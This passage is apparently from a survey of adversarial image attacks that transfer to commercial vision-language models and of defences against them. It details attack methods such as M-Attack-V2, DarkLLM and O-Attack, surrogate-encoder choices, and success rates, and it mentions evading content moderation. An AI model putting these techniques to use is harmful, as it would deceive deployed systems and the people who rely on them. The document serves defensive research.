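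For example, suppose each picture has only two groups, and the target's are a cake and a child. The altered picture's group A has a cost of 0.2 with the cake and 0.7 with the child, and its group B has costs of 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing A with the cake and B with the child costs 0.5 in total, and the opposite pairing costs 1.3. The algorithm allows mixtures of the two, but with the published settings it would put 98% of the weight on the cheaper pairing. Lowering this cost then makes group A more like a cake and group B more like a child. The full loss for each encoder is

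1 − cos(summary embeddings) + 0.2 × (transport cost).

FOA-Attack also gives less weight to encoders on which the loss is falling quickly, so that the attack doesn't concentrate on the easiest surrogate. The adjustment is small. If the loss falls by 10% on one encoder and by 1% on each of the other two, their weights become 0.94, 1.03 and 1.03.

The main test used 1,000 images and a stricter cut-off of 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

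| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.1 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.8 |

FOA-Attack beats M-Attack on all five models, and with 1,000 images the gains are far too large to be due to chance. But much of the improvement may come from a second attempt, because FOA-Attack runs again with five groups when an attack with three fails. In a smaller test on 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 73% of the time, FOA-Attack with three groups 76%, and with the second run 81%. On Claude 3.5 the figures were 10%, 12% and 16%. If FOA-Attack uses the victim model's answers to decide whether an attack has failed, it gets an extra attempt that M-Attack doesn't.

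The same study casts some doubt on AttackVLM's near-zero scores. AttackVLM succeeded on GPT-4o 39.7% of the time, despite the stricter cut-off, with a LAION-trained CLIP encoder as its only surrogate. Li and colleagues had measured 2% with what appears to be the same encoder. Sun, Wang and colleagues got 3% with another LAION-trained encoder, and Zhao, Li and colleagues got at most 5% on six newer models, whichever surrogate they used. Most of the evidence favours the low figures, but the difference between 2% and 40% suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

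Optimal transport in this form requires every group to be matched, so if part of the altered picture shows grass, the attack must match it with something even when the target contains nothing like it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) loosened this requirement for groups without a good match in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their version also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered picture during the attack, and they report that it beats earlier attacks on both open and commercial models. Colour changes worked poorly as a replacement for cropping in M-Attack, but they may still help as an addition.

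### DarkLLM and the models of 2025

M-Attack and FOA-Attack need a new search of hundreds of steps for every picture. DarkLLM, like AnyAttack, uses a trained generator whose perturbations work on many pictures. The attacker directs DarkLLM with a written instruction.

An attacker might ask the program to make a VLM see a pair of stuffed bears. A small language model, with 1 or 2 billion parameters, processes the instruction and outputs a short reply containing a special marker for this kind of attack. A small network converts the language model's internal numbers at that marker into an attack embedding. The generator starts from a 3 × 3 grid of random embeddings. In each of several stages, it mixes in the attack embedding and enlarges the grid, until the grid becomes a perturbation the size of a picture.

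During training, CLIP encoders compare the altered image with a target image whose human-written caption appears in the instruction. The error is used to update the generator and the language model together, so the language model learns which embedding produces which content. Other markers activate separate generators for untargeted attacks and for attacks on models that outline objects in images.

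Sun, Wang and colleagues used about 100 images to compare DarkLLM with earlier attacks. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the best version of AnyAttack and the larger version of DarkLLM.

| Victim | M-Attack | AnyAttack | DarkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 60 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 59 | 65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 53 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 46 | 61 |
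| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 87 | 56 | 65 |

M-Attack had the highest rate on every model, but its lead was smaller on the newer ones. On GPT-5-mini it was only 4 points ahead of DarkLLM, which could easily be chance. M-Attack's successes also tended to resemble the target more closely. On GPT-4o, the average similarity rating was 0.47 for M-Attack, 0.28 for DarkLLM and 0.22 for AnyAttack. On GPT-5-mini, M-Attack's average fell to 0.29.

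Changing the model affected the generators much less. AnyAttack's rate stayed between 44% and 60%, and DarkLLM's between 59% and 68%. M-Attack may have gained more from similarities between its CLIP surrogates and GPT-4o that later models don't share, though six models are too few to establish a trend. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested no Claude model, so their results don't cover the family that had resisted best.

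*DarkLLM*'s figures come from programmatic tests, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that adversarial images can also work in the standard browser interfaces of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described a picture of a panda as a dog. When the target was a picture of a bird and scissors, their answers only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

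### M-Attack-V2 and the newest models

Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the random crops that make M-Attack successful also make it inefficient. Gradients from successive steps had a cosine similarity of almost zero, even where the crops overlapped heavily, so each step pushed the shared pixels in a direction nearly unrelated to the last. One reason they give is that shifting the crop changes which pixels fall into each patch, which drastically changes a vision transformer's gradient. The other is that M-Attack also crops the target image, which changes what the attack is optimizing toward at each step.

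Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at every step. If the part of the gradient peculiar to one crop has variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between crops, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

Averaging ten crops reduces the variance to 0.1 of its original value if the crops are uncorrelated, but only to 0.28 if their pairwise correlation ρ is 0.2, because averaging can't remove what the crops have in common.

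M-Attack-V2 also crops the target only slightly and uses two similar pictures from MS-COCO as extra targets. It carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps and adds a second CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches. The multiple crops and extra targets contribute the most. Removing both lowered success by 19 points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 points on GPT-6 Luna.

The test used 100 image pairs and six commercial models, all newer than those in the other studies here. In the last column, the attack also uses two non-CLIP surrogates, the small open VLM InternVL3-1B and the image-only encoder DINOv2. The rates are in percent.

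| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 40 | 44 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 40 | 45 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 24 | 22 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 85 | 87 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 88 | 92 | 95 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 49 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |

OpenAI's models were more vulnerable than Anthropic's in 2025, but the order has since reversed. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and up to 98% on GPT-5, but at most 40% on the three GPT-6 models. On Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google's models were fairly vulnerable both times.

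The newer tests used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-4o. It may be stricter, which could explain part of the fall on OpenAI's models, but not the gap between them and Claude, Gemini and Grok, for which the same judge passed 85% or more of the answers. The rates on GPT-6 were also low in a test with 1,000 pairs, where M-Attack succeeded on 26% to 32% for the three GPT-6 models, 72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87% for Grok 4.7. Zhao, Li and colleagues didn't repeat the Claude test at that scale.

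SGHA-Attack scored at most 4% on any of the six models in this comparison, although the paper that introduced it reported 79% on GPT-4o. Zhao, Li and colleagues had to use the target image in place of the generated pictures that the attack normally relies on. They may also have left out the M-Attack cropping used in the original tests on commercial models, so their result probably understates what SGHA-Attack can do.

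With half the budget, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on the GPT-6 models, 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% on Grok 4.7. At 4/255 it reached 57% on Grok 4.7 but no more than 20% on the other models in that test, which didn't include Claude. These perturbations are hard to see. People asked to sort altered from unaltered pictures spotted 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at the full budget and 27% at half the budget. When participants in another test had to pick out the most altered half of a set of pictures, they picked 84% of AnyAttack's images and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

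### Low success with one attack doesn't make a model robust

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found OpenAI's newer models harder to mislead with M-Attack, which had success rates of 29% on GPT-5.4, 38% on Gemini 3.1 and 43% on Claude 4.6. Their own attack, O-Attack, used the same three CLIP encoders and reached 77%, 81% and 82% on the same models. Across ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1%, FOA-Attack 44.0% and M-Attack 36.2%.

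O-Attack matches the altered picture to a target image and several written descriptions of that image. It compares several of the encoders' last layers, not only their final outputs. It switches off random parts of the encoders during the attack and penalises a perturbation that works much better on some encoders or views than on others. All these measures make the perturbation less likely to depend on the quirks of one surrogate.

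Since the surrogates were the same, a lack of similarity to CLIP can't be the only reason GPT-5.4 resisted M-Attack. M-Attack did not use most of the useful information in those encoders. The same may be true for the GPT-6 models, where M-Attack-V2 used only one more CLIP encoder than M-Attack but did far better.

Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack also got unsafe images past content moderation. They found that increasing a model's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it and sometimes made the attack stronger.

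### Patch size and the Claude models

Commercial developers don't publish enough about their image encoders for researchers to explain these differences directly. Researchers can instead change the surrogate model and test which victim models become easier or harder to fool. The clearest such result concerns patch size.

Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack. Without ViT-B/32, the success rate on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, while the rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly changed. Without ViT-g/14, the success rate fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0, but only from 26% to 17% on Claude 3.5.

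Zhao, Li and colleagues tried pairs of surrogates with the same patch size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 92 | 6 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 91 | 16 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 59 | 70 |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91 | 81 | 5 |

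The FOA-Attack study contains a third piece of evidence, from a different attack called AttackVLM. On Claude 3.7, AttackVLM succeeded 7.3% of the time with ViT-B/32 as its surrogate and about 1% of the time or less with the other two encoders. On GPT-4o, ViT-B/32 was the worst surrogate of the three. So it is well established that these Claude models responded mainly to perturbations made using encoders with large patches, and that much of their apparent robustness in 2025 came from a poor choice of surrogates.

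The reason is still unknown. Claude's encoder may have used large patches. On open encoders, whose patch sizes are public, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that perturbations made on CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches transferred to other such encoders much better than perturbations made on CLIP encoders with smaller patches did. But large patches also produce coarser patterns, which would survive better if Claude's service shrank the picture or if its encoder relied more on overall shape. Li and colleagues prefer an explanation similar to the one about shape. They suggest that Claude puts more weight on consistent content, while GPT-4o and Gemini put more on detail. In their tests, crops covering only 10% to 40% of the picture worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude 3.5, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

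AnyAttack left open whether a surrogate needs to have learned from human-written text. The results with the DINOv2 pair show that it doesn't, since both encoders learned without captions and images made with the two together misled GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro most of the time.

### Encoder ancestry, preprocessing and training

Attacks made on CLIP should transfer more easily to a commercial encoder that is derived from CLIP or was trained on similar data in a similar way. Results on open models offer some support for this. In the FOA-Attack study, M-Attack succeeded 68% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, which contains a CLIP encoder, 53% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 21% on Gemma 3 12B. These models also differ in age, size and training, so their relation to CLIP is only one possible reason for the differences. Google develops both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemini 2.0 was about twice as vulnerable as Gemma in the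 same study, so a shared developer is a poor guide to how a model will respond.

Adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 as surrogates raised attack success by 13 points on GPT-6 Astra, 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 on GPT-6 Luna. These gains are the best evidence on the ancestry of the three models' image encoders. They would make sense if the encoders had moved further from CLIP, but a more varied ensemble tends to help anyway. The other three models had little room for a comparable gain because attacks on them already succeeded at least 95% of the time.

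Image preprocessing is harder to assess. A service may resize, compress or tile a picture before encoding it, and any of these steps could weaken a perturbation. Compression alone seems unlikely to matter much. When Zhao, Li and colleagues saved M-Attack's images as JPEGs at quality 75, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o, 76% on Gemini 2.5 and 34% on Claude 3.7, close to its usual rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They applied this compression themselves, so the test doesn't show what the developers' own systems do. Resizing and tiling remain plausible explanations, but nobody outside the companies can check them directly.

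Judging by the results on reasoning models, training a model to reason in text probably gives little protection. OpenAI may have trained its GPT-6 models on adversarial images or replaced their image encoder, but both ideas are speculation.

Better vision may make some models easier to mislead, because a model that picks up finer detail in ordinary pictures might also pick up more of the detail that an attacker has hidden. When M-Attack worked on the newer Claude, Gemini and Grok models, their answers often contained more of the target than GPT-4o's did. Every keyword appeared in 30% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 33% from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 40% from Grok 4.7, compared with 13% from GPT-4o. But the GPT-6 models presumably have good vision too, and M-Attack got every keyword into only 10% of GPT-6 Astra's answers and 6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

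## Whether sturdier image encoders stop transferred attacks

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the GPT-6 models owe their resistance to training on adversarial images. With open VLMs, researchers can test whether such training helps by giving a model an encoder trained to resist perturbations and then attacking it. At small perturbation budgets, such an encoder blocks nearly all attacks transferred from ordinary CLIP encoders. There is much less evidence that it does so at the larger budgets common in attack papers, or when the attacker's surrogate encoder was also trained to resist perturbations.

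### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. For each batch of pictures, PGD first searches for perturbations within a budget ε that damage the encoder's output as much as possible. The program then adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the output for the perturbed pictures back towards the right one. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the weights that minimise

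Σ max L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where the sum runs over the training pictures. Each correction changes the encoder, so PGD has to search again for the next batch. With ten PGD steps, every weight update needs ten extra gradient calculations. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune a finished CLIP encoder instead of training one from the beginning.

The defender also has to decide what the "right" output is, and this choice determines whether the training needs labels.

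### Class labels or the encoder's own embeddings

TeCoA, which *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced, uses class labels. It turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the encoder to match the perturbed picture to the right phrase. With tᵧ for that phrase and tₖ for each phrase on the list, the loss is

−log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(tᵧ))) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(tₖ))) ].

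The original training used a budget of only 1/255 and two PGD steps, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025).

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which keeps this loss and adds two terms to limit overfitting to the labelled pictures. One term keeps the encoder's class probabilities for a perturbed picture close to those the original CLIP gives for the same perturbed picture. The other keeps them close to the encoder's own probabilities for the unaltered picture. On 16 datasets with a budget of 1/255, PMG-AFT classified 32.0% of perturbed pictures correctly, against 27.0% for TeCoA. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, lowered these figures to 17.9% and 10.3%, so the weaker test had overstated the robustness of both methods.

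The extra terms don't fully prevent overfitting. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), an encoder trained with PMG-AFT on ImageNet correctly classified 39.4% of perturbed ImageNet pictures, but an average of only 19.7% on four other datasets with ImageNet classes and different kinds of pictures. The paper's own method, AdvFLYP, trains on captioned web images and scored 31.2% on ImageNet and 20.6% on the other four, so the advantage of training on ImageNet labels didn't extend to those datasets.

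Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, dropped text altogether. Their method, FARE, compares the perturbed picture's embedding with the embedding that the original encoder, f₀, gives the unaltered picture:

‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

The untargeted attack that needs no label pushes an image's embedding away from where it started. FARE does nearly the opposite by training the encoder to keep the embedding in place.

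FARE also makes it easier to put the new encoder into an existing VLM. TeCoA's loss depends only on the direction of an embedding. If training changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity to every phrase stays the same, but the VLM's connector receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. FARE penalizes this change with a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. Keeping the embedding close to the original also limits changes in its similarity to text. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding of length r moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/r, which is 0.1 when r is 10 and d is 0.5.

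Both methods trained the encoder on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives percentages, except in the LLaVA rows, which average two accuracy rates and two CIDEr captioning scores. The attacker had the hardened encoder's weights, so the test assumed an attacker who knew of the defence.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
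|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 74.9 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 33.3 |
| 13 other datasets, unaltered | 73.1 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| 13 other datasets, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, unaltered | 76.2 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, attacked at 4/255 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 |

Labels helped with the classes they named, but on everything else the label-free encoder was about as robust and lost less accuracy on clean images. A defender can therefore do adversarial training without labels, as AnyAttack did when training its generator. In both cases, however, the starting point was a CLIP encoder that had learned from captions.

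### Images made on ordinary CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transfer between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They attacked the versions of both models that use the ordinary CLIP encoder, at a budget of 4/255, then tested the resulting images on versions with hardened encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores on MS-COCO.

| Model attacked | Victim | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
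| LLaVA | LLaVA | 3.1 | 95.7 | 105.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 25.5 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

With FARE, the two models score 102.4 and 74.1 on unaltered pictures, so the transferred images did essentially no harm. Some scores are higher under attack because the attack test used only 500 pictures. These attackers didn't know of the defence, since they computed every image on the encoder that the defender had replaced.

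In a separate test, an attacker with the hardened weights and 10,000 steps per image tried to make LLaVA output one of six set sentences, such as advice to sell stocks. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produced the exact sentence in all 150 attempts, even at a budget of 2/255. With either hardened encoder, it never did at budgets up to 4/255. However, AnyAttack and M-Attack aim for a description of a chosen scene, which is an easier goal than an exact sentence.

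### Robust-LLaVA and larger encoders

Two passes through ImageNet is very little adversarial training. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used two encoders that other researchers had trained far more heavily. The encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, have 632 million and about a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's usual encoder. Both had been adversarially trained on web-scale data, guided by CLIP's text encoder, and then on labelled ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 4/255. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with each encoder, which takes more work than swapping in FARE's encoder.

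When the attacker had access to all the weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLaVA scored 76.6 on MS-COCO captioning with ViT-G, 35.1 with FARE and 3.6 with ordinary CLIP.

Malik and colleagues also tested the adversarial images made on each version of LLaVA against all the other versions. The table gives MS-COCO captioning scores at a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the limit used in training.

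| Encoder in the surrogate | Victim: ordinary CLIP | Victim: FARE | Victim: ViT-H | Victim: ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| ViT-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| ViT-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Images made on ordinary CLIP again did almost nothing to the hardened models, including FARE. Images made on FARE, however, cut ordinary CLIP's score by about two-thirds. This fits the claim in *Defense That Attacks* that robust models make good surrogates.

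In tests by Malik and colleagues, adversarial images made on ViT-G lowered ViT-H's score by 14% and FARE's by 15%. Neither loss is large, and the two are similar even though only ViT-H belongs to the same family as ViT-G. These results hardly support the paper's conclusion that attacks transfer strongly between ViT-H and ViT-G because of their shared family.

The tests between ViT-H and ViT-G also come closest to simulating a realistic informed attacker, who knows that the victim has a hardened encoder and can get a similar one but not the same weights. Such an attacker lowered ViT-G's score by 14%, while an attacker with ViT-G's weights lowered it by 58%. All the models used the same language model, which if anything should have helped the attacker.

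### What the larger encoders cost

The larger encoders made LLaVA worse at ordinary pictures. With ViT-G, accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, fell from 75.7% to 68.0%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, it fell from 44.1% to 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE. A developer whose users upload screenshots and documents would probably find ViT-G's drop unacceptable. The model also performed badly under some natural disturbances. As fog in the pictures went from light to heavy, ViT-G's captioning score dropped by 57%, compared with 14% for ordinary CLIP.

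When Malik and colleagues used both encoders side by side, LLaVA's captioning score on unaltered pictures returned to 125.9. But an attacker with the weights could bring it down to 18.1 at 4/255, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone under the same, somewhat weaker attack. The combination was hardly more robust than ordinary CLIP alone. It would presumably be vulnerable to transferred attacks too, since anyone can download the weaker encoder.

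### Captions as a middle course

In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combined FARE's loss with captions. Their method, DAFT, also trains at 4/255. Its caption term compares the perturbed picture with its own caption, t, and with whichever other caption in the batch is most similar to it, t′:

max( cos(f(x + δ), g(t′)) − cos(f(x + δ), g(t)) + 0.2, 0 ).

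If the similarities are 0.15 for the wrong caption and 0.25 for the right one, the term is 0.10. It reaches zero only when the right caption's similarity is 0.2 higher than the wrong one's. DAFT adds half of FARE's squared distance to this term.

Wang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on MS-COCO, the dataset they used for DAFT, and then varied the training signal. The table shows average scores under attack at 2/255 when the attacker has the model's weights.

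| Training signal | Classification | Captioning | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings and class labels | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Captions only | 33.7 | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Clean embeddings only (FARE) | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Clean embeddings and captions (DAFT) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |

Captions improved FARE slightly, and labels seem to have made it considerably worse. However, the first row is identical to PMG-AFT's scores elsewhere in the paper, so it may describe that method, which matches class probabilities instead of embeddings.

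Using MS-COCO probably also hurt the label-based methods, because its pictures often show several objects, so a single class describes them poorly. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet, TeCoA and FARE were almost equally robust on other datasets at 4/255. In the MS-COCO comparison, which used a slightly different set of tests, TeCoA scored 16.5% and FARE 21.6%.

To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA and tested the resulting images on OpenFlamingo, then did the reverse, both with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets.

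| Victim's encoder | LLaVA, unaltered pictures | OpenFlamingo to LLaVA | LLaVA to OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 102.4 | 29.6 | 10.2 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 55.0 | 22.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 57.5 | 34.3 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 64.8 | 35.5 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 65.4 | 39.5 |

DAFT had the highest score under attack in both directions, though it beat FARE only slightly on LLaVA. It beat the label-based methods on LLaVA because its captions were better before the attack. It kept 81% of its ordinary score under attack, compared with 85% for TeCoA and 87% for PMG-AFT. TeCoA brought almost no benefit on questions about pictures. Under the transferred attack, LLaVA answered 43.6% correctly with TeCoA and 43.0% with ordinary CLIP, because using TeCoA lowered accuracy on unattacked images about as much as the attack lowered it with ordinary CLIP.

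FARE lost about a fifth of its captioning score on LLaVA in this test, but in the two earlier studies it lost nothing to images made on ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues don't state which encoder their images were made on. If it was the victim's own hardened encoder, the attacker knew of the defence and had an exact copy of it, which would explain the loss. If it was ordinary CLIP, the result conflicts with both earlier studies.

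### Training at 4/255 against attacks at 16/255

FARE, Robust-LLaVA and DAFT all rely on training at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while most targeted attacks on commercial models use 16/255, which lets each pixel value change four times as much. Transfer tests at 4/255 are also easy for a defender to pass, since even M-Attack usually failed on GPT-4o at that budget.

Protection weakens once the attack exceeds the training budget. In Malik and colleagues' tests, attackers with full access to the model and a budget of 8/255 made LLaVA with FARE output a chosen sentence in 12% of attempts, but they never succeeded with ViT-G. Under an untargeted attack of the same size, DAFT's average captioning score fell to 20.6, about a quarter of its ordinary level. An attacker without the weights would do less damage, so these results don't predict how well a transferred image would work.

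Malik and colleagues ran one transfer test at 16/255, again using only undefended surrogates. They ran SSA-CWA on six encoders at once, including four CLIP-style transformers and a SigLIP model, to stop LLaVA from recognising the main object in 100 pictures. The versions with ViT-H and ViT-G recognised the object 10 to 12 points more often than the next best hardened model, though with 100 pictures, part of that gap could be chance.

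All of these transfer tests were untargeted. A hardened encoder might resist M-Attack or AnyAttack even better, because a targeted attack has to produce one particular embedding. But M-Attack works by adding recognisable details of the target to the image, and an encoder that responds to visible content could detect those too. Testing M-Attack images computed on FARE or ViT-H against ViT-G at 16/255 would show much better how well the defence works in practice.

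### Cleaning the picture first

Only someone who can change a model's weights can use adversarial training. A company that builds on a commercial VLM can still process images before submitting them, to try to destroy any adversarial perturbation.

JPEG compression weakens transferred attacks, but not reliably. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), it lowered an attack's average success on eight open and commercial VLMs from 43% to 29%. Diffusion-based purification, or DiffPure, lowered it to 26%, the best result of the four methods tested. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

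Some attacks survive compression better than others. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 remained strong after JPEG compression in tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also used DiffPure at two strengths to clean images before giving them to the same three models. It reduced the success of every attack, but M-Attack-V2 remained the most effective even at the higher strength, where they describe the process as close to generating a new image. Stronger cleaning removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so it can erase details a model needs, such as the small print on a receipt.

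Neither study reports testing its cleaning against an attacker who prepared for it. Such an attacker could compress or purify the altered picture at every step before computing the gradient, much as M-Attack already crops and resizes it, and so favour perturbations that survive it. The measured reductions are therefore best read as the effect of cleaning on attacks that weren't designed to withstand it.
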